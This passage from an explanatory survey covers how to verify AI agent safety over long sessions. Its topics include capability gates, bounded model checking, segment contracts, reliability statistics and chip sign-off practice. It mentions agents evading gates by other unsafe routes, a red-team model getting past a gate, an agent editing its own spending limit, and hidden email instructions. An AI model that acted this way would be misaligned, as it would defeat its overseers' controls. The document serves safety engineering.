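The results may also make the policy look better than it is, because Sistla and colleagues refined it by running it on benchmark traces. The replays also use recorded agents, which cannot react to a refusal. Dantas and colleagues describe a single study of agents handling transactions in which a gate blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low. Tether's invariants hold however the agent reacts, but the replays cannot show how much useful work it would complete.

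### What Tether's proof assumes

The Lean proof is about sequences of abstract actions, and it applies to a real session only if Tether translates the system calls into these actions without missing anything. Tether translates cautiously, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, it assumes that data passed between them. But nobody has proved the translation correct. The guarantee also depends on the operating system, the sandbox and the network proxy working properly.

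Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random chains of file operations, running them through many system mechanisms, and comparing the resulting labels with the correct ones. They also tested it by having another language model try to get past the gate in ten tasks. The model succeeded 40 per cent of the time against an early version. After they fixed the gaps it found, it never succeeded against the third version.

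A proof shows that correct labels keep the agent safe over runs of any length, but Tether's labeling of commands has only been tested. If Tether mislabeled one command in 100,000, an agent that ran more commands would be more likely to encounter the error.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

Some harnesses limit the order of actions as well as the actions themselves. The developer defines a graph in which each node is a model call, a tool or a human approval, and the arrows show which steps may follow each one. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph automatically from programs written in four common agent frameworks and checks it before deployment.

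For example, a shop might require a fresh human approval before every refund. Agentproof turns the rule into a state machine with three states: "no approval", "approved" and "violation". An approval moves the machine to "approved". A refund then moves it back to "no approval", but a refund without an approval moves it to "violation". The tool searches every reachable combination of a node in the graph and a state of the machine. A graph with 12 nodes has at most 36 combinations, so the search soon checks them all. The result then covers paths of any length, including those that repeat a loop a thousand times. The search took under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

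The exact rule matters in a long session because a weaker check can miss refunds that lack their own approval. For the weaker check, Agentproof can delete the approval nodes and test whether the agent can still reach the refund tool. If the agent can't, every path to a first refund passes through an approval. But a loop might lead from the first refund straight to a second, so an approval at step 3 could be the only one before a refund at step 300.

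Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows. It found structural defects, such as dead ends, in 27 per cent of them and missing human approval in 55 per cent. They built the workflows themselves to test the tool, so these figures are not estimates of how common the problems are among agents in use.

The verdict is reliable only if Agentproof extracts the graph correctly and the framework follows it. If the agent can add nodes during the session, the developer has to check the new graph. The graph also leaves out data such as a running total. If an agent may call any tool at any time, its graph permits every order of actions, so only a gate can enforce a rule about order.

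### Making sessions fit the bound

When no proof covers sessions of every length, the engineer can split a long session into segments no longer than the checked horizon. After 60 steps, for example, the harness might stop the agent, reset it, or pause it for inspection. The bounded verdict applies to a segment only if that segment starts in a state the check covered.

The refund agent with compaction fails this condition. Compaction is only a partial reset because it does not undo earlier spending. The second segment can therefore start with a total of 500, but the bounded check covered only a starting total of 0.

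*Step limits.* If the harness ends each session at step 60 and starts the next one from the checked state, no session pays out more than 500. However, the shop may care about its daily total, and ten sessions in a day can pay out 5,000. Restarting the agent doesn't enforce a limit that spans sessions.

*Full resets.* A reset restores the checked starting state only if it restores everything the verdict depends on. Suppose the gate reads its limit, 500, from a settings file at the start of each segment, and the agent can edit that file. A 60-step check of one segment finds no violation, because the gate reads the limit before the agent can change it. But if the agent changes the limit in the file to 5,000 and the reset clears only the agent's context, the second segment starts with the wrong limit.

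Notes that only the agent reads don't affect a proof about the gate, but they can invalidate a test of how the model behaves. Testing an agent from an empty workspace shows little about how the same agent will behave when it starts with files from 60 earlier steps, some of which may contain instructions copied from a web page. But deleting those files would defeat the purpose of many long sessions. The Salesforce agent that worked through 47 context resets could continue only because it still had its files.

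*Periodic checks.* The harness can also check the state after each segment and stop the session if the check fails. The engineer needs to have proved that the next segment is safe whenever the checked condition holds, and the check needs to finish before the next action. At step 60, for example, the refund total is still within the limit, so a check of the total alone would let the session continue, while a check that the copy equals the total would stop it before the next payment.

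### Contracts between segments

A *contract* makes this condition explicit. The engineer gives each segment a *precondition*, which must hold when it starts, and a *postcondition*, which it must establish by the time it ends. The proof has two parts:

1. From every state that satisfies the precondition, a segment of up to *n* steps contains no violation and ends in a state that satisfies the postcondition.
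2. The postcondition of each segment implies the precondition of the next.

If the session starts in a state that satisfies the first precondition, any number of segments is safe. This is *assume-guarantee* reasoning, a form of induction in which each step is a whole segment, so the condition has to hold only where segments meet. But the bounded check must start from every state that satisfies the precondition, which can be much harder than starting from one.

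Suppose the harness reads the payment provider's ledger before each segment and gives the gate an allowance of 500 minus the amount already paid. The gate admits requests up to the allowance and deducts each payment from it. The precondition is that the amount paid plus the allowance is at most 500. Each payment raises the amount paid and lowers the allowance equally, so the sum stays the same within the segment. Even if compaction destroys the allowance, the harness calculates a new one before the next segment. But if the ledger does not yet show payments totaling 30, the allowance is 30 too high and the total paid can reach 530.

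Contracts are harder to write for the language model itself, because nobody can state its intentions as a precondition that a program can test. A program can test whether the summary repeats the rules word for word. This test is worth running because agents in Chen's experiment never broke a rule that the summary had kept. But that result covers only seven models under test conditions, so it does not prove part 1 of the contract.

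*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) recommends attaching a contract to each skill and having a separate verifier check the agent's actions, states or outputs against it. A failed criterion shows which step went wrong, which helps more with repairs than knowing only that the task failed. The user then has to trust the verifier too. Because the verifier examines only the run that took place, it could catch a broken postcondition before the next segment starts but could not establish that every run meets that postcondition.

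### A bound of 100 tool calls

Metere, a consultant, has published a method that combines a gate, a bounded check and a runtime check. It comes from a preprint about Metere's own open-source framework, enclawed, and has three layers:

1. A program analyses the skill's scripts and works out every effect they could have on the system. All of them must be on the manifest.
2. Typed dispatch rejects any tool call whose capability is not on the manifest.
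3. A bounded model checker looks for a session of up to about 100 tool calls in which the outside world changes without an approved entry in the audit log.

The figure of 100 comes from the runtime's buffer, which typically holds about that many calls before the runtime empties it and compares the log with what has happened. Metere relies on this comparison for longer sessions.

The comparison can find an unlogged change only after the change has occurred. The companion paper, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026), explains that the buffer holds reversible changes, such as edits to local files, and can undo them, so the comparison could prevent lasting harm from those changes. For irreversible actions such as payments and emails, the runtime obtains approval, carries out the action and then logs the result. If an email has gone out without a log entry, the comparison can only reveal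 this and stop the session. The prior approval does prevent harm, but it applies to every irreversible call and does not depend on the bound.

The papers also differ on when the comparison runs. In the companion paper, it runs between rounds of the session. The later paper describes it as running whenever the buffer empties, but also as running at session boundaries. If it ran only at the end of the session, an unlogged change at call 101 could go unnoticed for thousands of calls. Metere also doesn't show that a session that passes the comparison is back in a state covered by the 100-call search, so the search result cannot be assumed to hold for the next buffer.

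Metere's main theorem is that a skill never exceeds its declared capabilities in any session. The proof relies only on the first two layers: scripts have no undeclared effects, undeclared tool calls never reach the outside world, and there is no other way to act. It does not limit the number of calls or use the bounded layer. However, Metere's definition of exceeding capabilities also counts requests that the gate refuses, so an agent that requests an undeclared payment has exceeded its capabilities even if the gate refuses the request. The theorem therefore needs to be narrowed to what the first two layers support, which is that no undeclared action takes effect.

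The bounded layer concerns the audit log, and even there the bound may be unnecessary. If every admitted call in the model gets a log entry and no refused call changes the world, each step preserves the property being checked, so induction proves it for sessions of any length. If the real logging code can fail but the model leaves out such failures, checking 100 calls won't reveal them any more than checking 10 would.

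Metere's software, enclawed, also differs from the methods in the theorems. The first theorem assumes an analysis of the scripts that never misses an effect, while enclawed searches the scripts for known text patterns. For the bounded layer, enclawed tries every sequence of calls one by one instead of using a solver. Metere considers this practical up to about 8 calls for a skill with ten capabilities.

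In the worked example, by contrast, the solver Z3 reports no violation within 100 calls, after a few seconds. The skill has three capabilities, so each call has four possibilities, counting all undeclared capabilities as one. That gives about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ sequences of 100 calls. Trying them all at a billion sequences a second would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years, so the supplied program, which searches exhaustively, could not have produced the result. With the computation needed to check 8 calls for ten capabilities, it could check about 14 calls for three. Metere notes that users can plug in a solver such as Z3. Without one, the exhaustive search of this skill ends near call 14, and the runtime does not compare the log with the world until around call 100.

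## Estimating long-session risk from short tests

A proof about the gate does not cover harm the gate cannot detect, such as wrong advice to a customer. To estimate how often such harm occurs, an engineer has to run the agent and count failures. Suppose the agent will work in sessions of 5,000 steps, but the engineer tests it in sessions of 100 steps. A session fails if it contains at least one event the engineer has decided must not happen.

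### What clean tests support

If each test session fails independently with probability *p*, then *n* sessions all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1 per cent and *n* = 299, this is 4.95 per cent, so an agent that fails in 1 per cent of sessions or more would pass all 299 tests less than one time in 20. Statisticians say that 299 sessions without a failure support a failure probability of at most 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This does not mean that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely it seemed before the tests that the agent would meet it.

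The limit is close to 3/*n*, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many tests:

| Failure probability supported, per session | Clean sessions needed | Steps, if sessions last 100 | Steps, if sessions last 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 | 145,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 1,495,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 | 14,975,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,995,600 | 149,780,000 |

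These figures hold only if every test passes. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 sessions to support a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, and the engineer must choose the plan before seeing the results.

The sessions must also be independent. Suppose the engineer runs 30 tasks ten times each. If the agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, the nine repeats of each task add no information, and 30 clean tasks support an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 9.5 per cent. The tasks must also resemble the ones the agent will get in use, and the judge must detect failures. If a language model judges the tests and misses half of the failed sessions, 299 apparently clean sessions support a limit of 2 per cent instead of 1.

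### From 100 steps to 5,000

A session of 5,000 steps contains 50 segments of 100 steps. If each segment fails with a probability of at most 1 per cent, given that no earlier one has failed, the agent gets through all 50 with a probability of at least 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 per cent. The chance of failure in the long session is therefore at most 39.5 per cent, so an agent that looks quite safe in the tests could still fail in nearly two long sessions in five.

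This calculation assumes that the conditional failure probability of each later segment is no higher than that of the tested ones. The tests do not support this assumption, since they all stopped at step 100. The assumption also has to hold for the first segment, but the first 100 steps of a large project may involve different work from a small task that the agent finishes in 100 steps.

To support a limit of 1 per cent for the whole session, the engineer can run 299 full sessions without a failure, which takes 1,495,000 steps. Alternatively, the engineer can assume a constant hazard and run short sessions. Each 100-step segment may then fail with a probability of only about 0.02 per cent, and supporting that limit takes 14,904 clean segments, or 1,490,400 steps. The short tests save only 4,600 steps and depend on the constant-hazard assumption. They do finish sooner if the engineer runs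 many at once, and they may cost less per step because the agent's context stays short.

If the hazard may rise after the last tested step, short tests alone cannot put a limit below 100 per cent on the risk of failure in a long session. An agent that never fails passes every 100-step test, and so does an agent that always fails at step 101. More tests of the same length could not tell them apart. The refund agent with compaction fails in the same way at step 61 if it always requests 10.

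Any inference from finite tests needs some assumption of this kind. In *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing*, Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues (2013) give examples such as an upper limit on the system's number of states and uniform behaviour over some range of inputs. They write that such assumptions express "the gap between the success of a finite test campaign and conformance".

### Constant, rising and falling hazard

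The *Weibull* curve is a common way to describe how a hazard changes. It gives the probability of getting through *t* steps as exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *s* sets the scale and *k* (unrelated to the *k* in k-induction) sets the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* = 1, rises if *k* > 1 and falls if *k* < 1.

The shape makes an enormous difference over 5,000 steps. All four agents in this table have the same 1 per cent chance of failing within 100 steps:

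| Shape *k* | Hazard | Chance of failing within 5,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Falling | 6.9% |
| 1 | Constant | 39.5% |
| 1.5 | Rising | 97.1% |
| 2 | Rising | Almost 100% |

The hazard could rise as notes go out of date or compactions remove rules. It could fall if the riskiest decisions come early, or if the harness gains new checks during the session.

The hazard can also appear to fall because the tests mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 0.1 per cent per step and the other half 10 per cent. At the first step, the average hazard is about 5 per cent. By step 51, almost all the sessions on hard tasks have failed, and the average hazard among the remaining sessions is only 0.15 per cent. The agent has not become more reliable at any task, and a user with a hard task still faces a 10 per cent risk at every step.

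The 39.5 per cent limit still holds for a mix of tasks if the hazard on each task is constant or falling. The pooled risk over 5,000 steps is then lower than the calculated figure, because the failures are concentrated in the hard tasks. But the limit applies to a task drawn at random from the same mix, and an agent that works only on the hard tasks can fail much more often.

### The half-life of an agent

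In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a constant hazard as a simple model of how AI agents fail on longer tasks. He used results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to do it, and an agent's *time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If the hazard is constant for each minute a person would need, this horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

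Under the model, an agent succeeds with probability *q* on tasks whose length is ln(*q*)/ln(0.5) times its half-life. This is about a third of the half-life for 80 per cent success, a seventh for 90 per cent and a seventieth for 99 per cent. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

METR's data fit these predictions only roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, from which the constant-hazard model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies about three times. The paper also says that METR had too little data to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95 per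 cent. The prediction for 99 per cent is therefore an extrapolation, in the range that matters most for safety.

In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to this kind of data and found shape parameters of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. A shape parameter below 1 suggests that the hazard falls as a task goes on. In February, Ord accepted this analysis and concluded that agents' hazard is probably not constant. They do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50 per cent horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

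However, the shape of the pooled curve cannot show that the hazard falls within a task. Ord noted in 2025 that averaging over tasks with different constant hazards would produce the same pattern. Zhao (2026) proves a more general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a single-author preprint. A pooled Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 is compatible with any Weibull shape of 0.6 or more on the individual tasks, so the hazard on each task could be falling, constant or rising.

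Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these cases. If the hazard on each task is constant, two one-hour runs both succeed as often as one two-hour run of the same difficulty, because the agent is exposed to that hazard for two hours in total. If the hazard rises during a run, two one-hour runs both succeed more often, because they avoid the more dangerous second hour. For four runs, a constant hazard implies that the task length at which all four succeed half the time is a quarter of the ordinary horizon. In Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, cited by Zhao, that length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4, which points to a rising hazard.

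Zhao analyzed two METR data sets and found no statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older set, runs launched at different times suggested a rising hazard for the five leading models. In the newer set, nine of ten leading models appeared to have a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people rather than estimated.

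These results depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data, including that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. If task difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs for the task, the data would look the same even if the agent's hazard never rose during a run. Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths.

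METR's curves also measure success at tasks, with task length given in the minutes a human would need. They don't show how often per step an agent does something forbidden. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

### Checking Mittal's projections

Mittal used the constant-hazard model to project how often agents would complete longer tasks. The paper gives a mean per-step reliability, *r*, of 0.61 and states that success over *H* steps follows the power law *r*ᴴ. For 8 steps, that formula gives about 0.02, but the paper reports 0.42.

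The other projections differ even more from the plain power law. No single value of *r* fits them all, since projected success of 0.42 at 8 steps requires *r* = 0.897 and 0.24 at 100 steps requires *r* = 0.986. The rising hazard that Mittal infers cannot explain the gap, because it would push success below the power law.

Averaging over different tasks could explain it. The mean of 0.61 covers combinations of model and task that range from very easy to nearly impossible. Raising each combination's reliability to the power *H* and then averaging gives a much higher figure than averaging first, because the easy combinations keep succeeding. Suppose 8 of the 36 combinations had a per-step reliability of 1, 6 had 0.975, 7 had 0.87 and 15 had 0.14. Their mean is 0.61, and they reproduce all five published projections:

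| Steps | 0.61ᴴ | Mittal's projection | Average over the hypothetical combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.0006 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Averaging could explain the figures, but the match doesn't show that Mittal calculated them this way. Other sets of reliabilities would fit as well.

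If averaging is the explanation, the projections do not describe a typical agent. In the hypothetical set, nearly all of the 0.24 at 100 steps comes from the 8 combinations that never fail, while 15 of the others have almost no chance of reaching step 8. An engineer who planned for 24 per cent success would greatly underestimate the success rate on some tasks and greatly overestimate it on most. Mittal also applies the figures to well-known benchmarks by matching the number of steps, which assumes that a step in those benchmarks is about as hard as one in the synthetic tasks.

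### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plant software faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. If the failure rate is constant, this means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

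They then asked whether an engineer could reach the target by testing, fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. For six programs from an earlier experiment, they calculated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend held perfectly.

Engineers can estimate the combined failure rate of several imperfect safeguards by multiplying their separate rates, but only if the safeguards fail independently. For example, if an agent attempts a harmful action once in 1,000 steps and a monitor independently misses one harmful action in 1,000, one harm per million steps would go unnoticed. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of a program and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.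 An agent and a monitor that are both language models might be fooled by the same document. Confirming independence at very low failure rates would take as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly.

Ordinary agents seldom need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and a well-funded developer can run 1.5 million steps of testing. But the testing required grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, so money and time eventually limit what any developer can establish.

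Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which combines the test results with what the engineer believed beforehand. They assume a constant hazard. For an engineer who starts with no information about it, the probability of getting through a further time *t* after a failure-free time *t*₀ is

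*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is thus 50 per cent. For the agent with 29,900 clean test steps, the chance of getting through a 5,000-step session is 29,900/34,900, or 86 per cent, so the chance of failure is 14 per cent. This is lower than the earlier 39.5 per cent because it averages over the possible hazards, whereas the earlier figure uses a nearly worst-case hazard. Reducing the chance of failure to 1 per cent takes 495,000 clean test steps. The formula assumes a constant hazard, so it does not help when the hazard rises.

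An engineer who already has good reason to trust the system needs fewer tests, but then most of the confidence comes from that earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but is tested for only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, the engineer must in effect believe that it does before testing starts.

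A good record with earlier versions gives only limited confidence in the next one. If all *n* earlier versions met their target, and the engineer had no prior opinion of the development process, the expected probability that the next version will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For ten successes, this is 92 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. An engineer who changes an agent's model or instructions after a failed test therefore cannot simply count the failure-free steps from before the change towards the new version's record.

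### Working from a partial belief

A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could justify. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, a later approach, the engineer states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst case for everything else.

For instance, suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that the payment code contains no fault that could cause an overpayment, but makes no claim about how often the code would fail if it did contain one. The code then passes 299 test sessions of 100 steps. Frequent failures would probably have shown up in these tests, and very rare ones would add little future risk, so the worst case lies in between. If the hazard is constant, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure in about 0.3 per cent of 100-step sessions, and the probability of an overpayment in a 5,000-step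 session is then 0.6 per cent.

Without the assumption of a constant hazard, the limit is 10 per cent. The code might contain a fault that never appears before step 101 and always appears soon after, and the tests could not lower the engineer's initial doubt about such a fault. But the engineer's 90 per cent belief that the code has no fault still applies in full to sessions of any length, because code without a fault stays safe for any number of steps. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) mention long-lived systems as one case where evidence that software may be perfect is especially useful.

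The 90 per cent is difficult to justify. A proof by induction is good evidence, but the model of the system it relies on may leave something out. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. A high probability of perfection would be hard to defend for the language model itself.

Engineers also disagree about whether such probabilities are worth calculating. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected practitioners think calculating them for design faults is infeasible and tempts people to delude themselves. Others have argued that because testing is infeasible, software should be certified without any numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that a low calculated confidence is useful to know. They also reject the view, attributed to them by others,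 that testing has a fixed numerical limit for every system. Faster computers have made far more testing possible since 1993, but the doubt is then whether the test software works and recognises every failure.

### Tests that reach the late steps

The most direct remedy is to run full-length tests. If 299 sessions of 5,000 steps all finish without a failure, they support the 1 per cent limit whether the hazard rises, falls or stays the same during a session. If each step takes ten seconds, a session lasts about 14 hours, but the engineer can run many at once. The result applies only to tasks like those tested, and only to the first 5,000 steps.

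The engineer can also save the agent's complete state late in a session and start short tests from there. Butler and Finelli describe this approach in a footnote, where they write that if the failure rate changes over a mission, testers would have to put the system into a random state from each point in the mission and give it random inputs. They considered this unrealistic for systems that were already too reliable to test even if their failure rate was constant.

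It is more practical for an agent with a modest target. Suppose that for each test the engineer picks one of the 50 segments at random, then picks a random session that reached that segment without failing, and runs the agent from its saved state for 100 steps. About 15,000 tests without a failure support an average failure probability of at most 0.02 per cent per segment, and therefore at most 1 per cent across all 50. This requires no assumption about how the hazard changes. It again takes about 1.5 million test steps, plus the steps needed to create the saved states.

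Late-state testing saves effort mainly when long sessions already exist, for example because users have run them. Starting many tests from each saved state saves even more effort, but it can miss failures that depend on the session's history. If an engineer runs 15 tests from each of 20 states and the history alone determines whether the agent fails, the 300 results are no more informative than 20. Engineers can also write late states by hand, such as a summary that omits a rule. These may reveal faults quickly, but engineers can't estimate a failure rate from them without knowing how often such states occur.

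*Rare-event sampling* makes failures more common in the tests and then corrects for it. In *importance sampling*, the tester overrepresents dangerous conditions. Suppose one session in 10,000 includes an email with a hidden instruction. The tester puts such an email in every test, and the agent obeys it in 2 of 1,000. The estimated failure rate in use is 0.002 × 0.0001, or one in 5 million sessions. Ordinary testing would need about 5 million sessions on average to find one such failure. The estimate is accurate only if the figure of one in 10,000 is, and an attacker could change that rate suddenly. It also leaves out every other cause of failure.

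In *splitting*, the tester runs many sessions for a short time, keeps those that have moved closest to a failure, copies them and continues from the copies. For the refund agent with random requests, these are the sessions with the highest refund totals. If each of eight stages is passed by one in 100 of the sessions that reach it, the probability of passing all eight is 10⁻¹⁶, and the tester can estimate it from a few thousand partial runs per stage. Splitting requires saved states and a measure of how close a session is to failure. The refund total is such a measure, but nobody has a reliable one for how close a language model is to ignoring a user's instructions.

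The engineer can keep counting clean sessions once the agent is in use. Sessions with real users solve the problem of unrepresentative tasks, at least until the users or their tasks change. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could enter service under less strict requirements, with the decision openly treated as one about acceptable risk. For an agent, the developer might limit sessions to 100 steps and double the limit after every 299 clean sessions, up to a final limit of 5,000. This takes about 3.4 million steps. The first sessions after each increase can still run longer than any tested before, so a person or a monitor should be ready to stop them before a failure does lasting harm.

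Data from use are also harder to interpret. The count includes only failures that someone notices. Users tend to stop sessions that are going badly, so those that reach step 4,000 are probably the easier ones, and the hazard seems to fall for the same reason as in a mix of easy and hard tasks. If a user stops a session just before the agent would have deleted the wrong files, the session counts as clean.

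## How certifiers and hardware engineers treat bounded proofs

Chip designers and aircraft engineers had to decide how far to trust bounded checks long before anyone applied them to AI agents. They can use a bounded check to find bugs, to support a safety argument alongside tests, or to replace tests. Replacing tests requires the strongest justification, because there may be nothing else to catch what the check misses.

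Finding bugs requires the least from a bounded check. If the solver finds a violation at step 61, the engineer can replay it on the real system and doesn't need the search to go deeper. In *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, Froleyks, Yu and colleagues describe reliance on "incomplete but deep" bounded model checking as common practice in industry.

A bounded checker can also generate tests. Sun, Brain and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and three engineering companies, propose this for safety-critical software. An engineer states each detailed requirement formally, and the checker generates tests that cover it. These tests are meant to replace the ones engineers now write by hand. The bound is only a minor problem here, because engineers can run each test on the real software. But the checker can't produce a test that needs more steps than the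 bound allows.

### Deriving a depth from a chip design

Some chip designers go further and treat a bounded result as if it were a full proof. In *Sign-off with Bounded Formal Verification Proofs*, Kim, Park and colleagues describe how engineers at Samsung Electronics and the verification company Oski Technology used bounded results for *sign-off*, the point at which the verification team commits to a design before manufacture.

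A formal verification tool returns a full proof of a property, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result with the number of clock cycles (the hardware equivalent of steps) it searched. Kim and colleagues report that engineers traditionally ignored inconclusive results, and that commercial tools labelled them "inconclusive" or "explored" rather than "bounded proof". They argue that an inconclusive result is as good as a full proof if all the "interesting" behaviour of the design occurs within the searched depth.

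This resembles a completeness threshold, but with a weaker guarantee. A completeness threshold rules out violations at any greater depth. Kim and colleagues estimate a sufficient depth from the design, and they acknowledge that many parts of the estimate are subjective. They use six sources of information:

1. *Latency.* They find the smallest number of cycles in which an input can produce an output.
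2. *Structures.* They list the counters, queues, memories and state machines, and find how many cycles it takes to fill or step through each one.
3. *Corner cases.* They write down unusual situations, such as a full queue behind a blocked output, and have the tool find the shortest run that reaches each.
4. *Coverage.* They measure how much of the design's code the runs within the proved depth can exercise.
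5. *Failures.* They count the counterexamples found at each depth while they develop the checks.
6. *Safety nets.* They continue to run simulations and searches that start deep inside the design, in case the estimate is too low.

Latency, structures and corner cases provide a target before the main proofs begin. The other three can show that the target was too low.

The first example is the crossbar of the OpenSPARC T1, an eight-core processor. The crossbar carries requests from the cores to the cache memory and other units. It has about 22,000 lines of code and over 30,000 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. The main property is that the output data must match the input data.

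The first data can come out after 4 cycles. Each destination can store 18 requests, so filling the last slot takes 17 more cycles, for a total of 21. Some requests consist of two packets, and some have to wait because the output has stalled. Including these cases raised the proof depth to 23, and Kim and colleagues added one cycle as a safety margin.

The tool reached only 13 of the 24 cycles within the eight-hour limit. The running time grew so quickly that Kim and colleagues estimated all 24 would take 991 days.

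### Reaching the depth by abstraction

The engineers simplified the model instead of running the tool for longer. An *abstraction* is a simpler version of a model, and it is *sound* if it permits everything that the original permits. If a sound abstraction has no violation within some depth, neither does the original. Because the abstraction may permit more than the original, a violation in it may not occur in the original, so the engineer has to examine it.

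One change narrowed the data paths, which left the required depth at 24 but gave the solver fewer bits to handle. The change is safe only if the crossbar handles all the removed bits the same way as the remaining ones.

The other change was to the starting values of two counters, which record where the crossbar will next write to and read from its storage. Both start at 0, so a run needs many cycles to reach the last storage location. The crossbar works equally well from any starting value as long as the two counters are equal, so Kim and colleagues let the solver start both at any shared value. The solver could then begin near the last location, which reduced the required depth from 24 cycles to 9.

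| Model | Depth required | Depth reached | Time to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 24 cycles | 13 cycles | 2.5 hours |
| Narrower data paths | 24 cycles | 16 cycles | 7.2 hours |
| Narrower data paths and free counters | 9 cycles | 9 cycles | 2.5 minutes |

In another example from Kim and colleagues, a component gives each request a tag and has to refuse requests when no tags are left. It has so many tags that refusals become possible only after 1,024 cycles. They replaced the component with a model that follows a single, arbitrarily chosen tag. Whenever this tag is in use, the model may signal that no tags are left, so refusals can occur almost immediately. They separately checked that the real component meets the model's assumptions. This is a form of the assume-guarantee reasoning used for contracts between segments.

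The method works well on the refund agent with compaction. The agent's context fills up after 60 steps, so an engineer who wanted to see what happens next would choose a depth of at least 61. That is deep enough to find the shortest violation, which has 61 steps.

An abstraction that allows compaction after any step, not only after every sixtieth, would expose the fault even sooner. In this model, an agent that always requests 10 can pay out 510 by step 51, so a search to 60 steps finds the violation. The model also covers a customer who fills the context early by pasting in a long document.

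The engineer can also let the session start with the total and the copy at any equal value up to 500. A violation then takes only two steps. Both numbers start at 500, the agent requests 0, and compaction resets the copy. The agent then requests 10, and the total rises to 510. The original agent can reach this starting state by requesting 10 at each of the first 59 steps.

### When the estimated depth is too small

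Kim and colleagues' other main example is a network that connects components on a chip, which they wanted to show never deadlocks. The smallest version, with two components on each side, has about 20,000 flip-flops. They concluded that the components that send requests could not cause a deadlock, and they divided the rest of the problem into three properties to prove: that the central part never deadlocks, that it follows the agreed protocol, and that the components that receive its output never deadlock if it follows that protocol.

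For the central part, the estimate was 3 cycles from latency, 13 from the structures and 29 from the deepest corner case. The tool reached 31 cycles in 12 hours. Kim and colleagues removed the communication protocol's limit of 256 pieces of data per transfer from the model, because nothing in the central part depends on it. Keeping the limit could have required a longer search, to a depth of at least 256.

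During development of the checks, the first counterexample appeared at cycle 17, most of the rest at cycle 18 and one at cycle 19. None appeared from cycle 20 on. Some of these counterexamples came from mistakes in the checks rather than bugs in the design, so counting them does not give the number of bugs the method found.

The same example shows why engineers should not rely on code coverage alone, since a run can execute every line of a program without producing every important combination of events. Runs of 20 cycles were enough to exercise all the code, but the deepest corner case needed 29. In the crossbar, every signal had changed value by cycle 21, two cycles before the deepest case. For the refund agent, tests of 60 steps could execute every line of the harness, including the compaction code, and still stop one step before the violation.

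The depths of earlier counterexamples can also be a misleading guide to how deep to search. Kim and colleagues often treat a depth as sufficient if it lies several cycles beyond the first counterexample and the search finds no more. They warn that this can fail when some events happen only at intervals. In their example, one unit can make requests only every fourth cycle. A bug involving that unit might appear eight cycles after the first counterexample, while the tool might search only seven cycles past it. For an agent that compacts every 60 steps, the interval is much longer.

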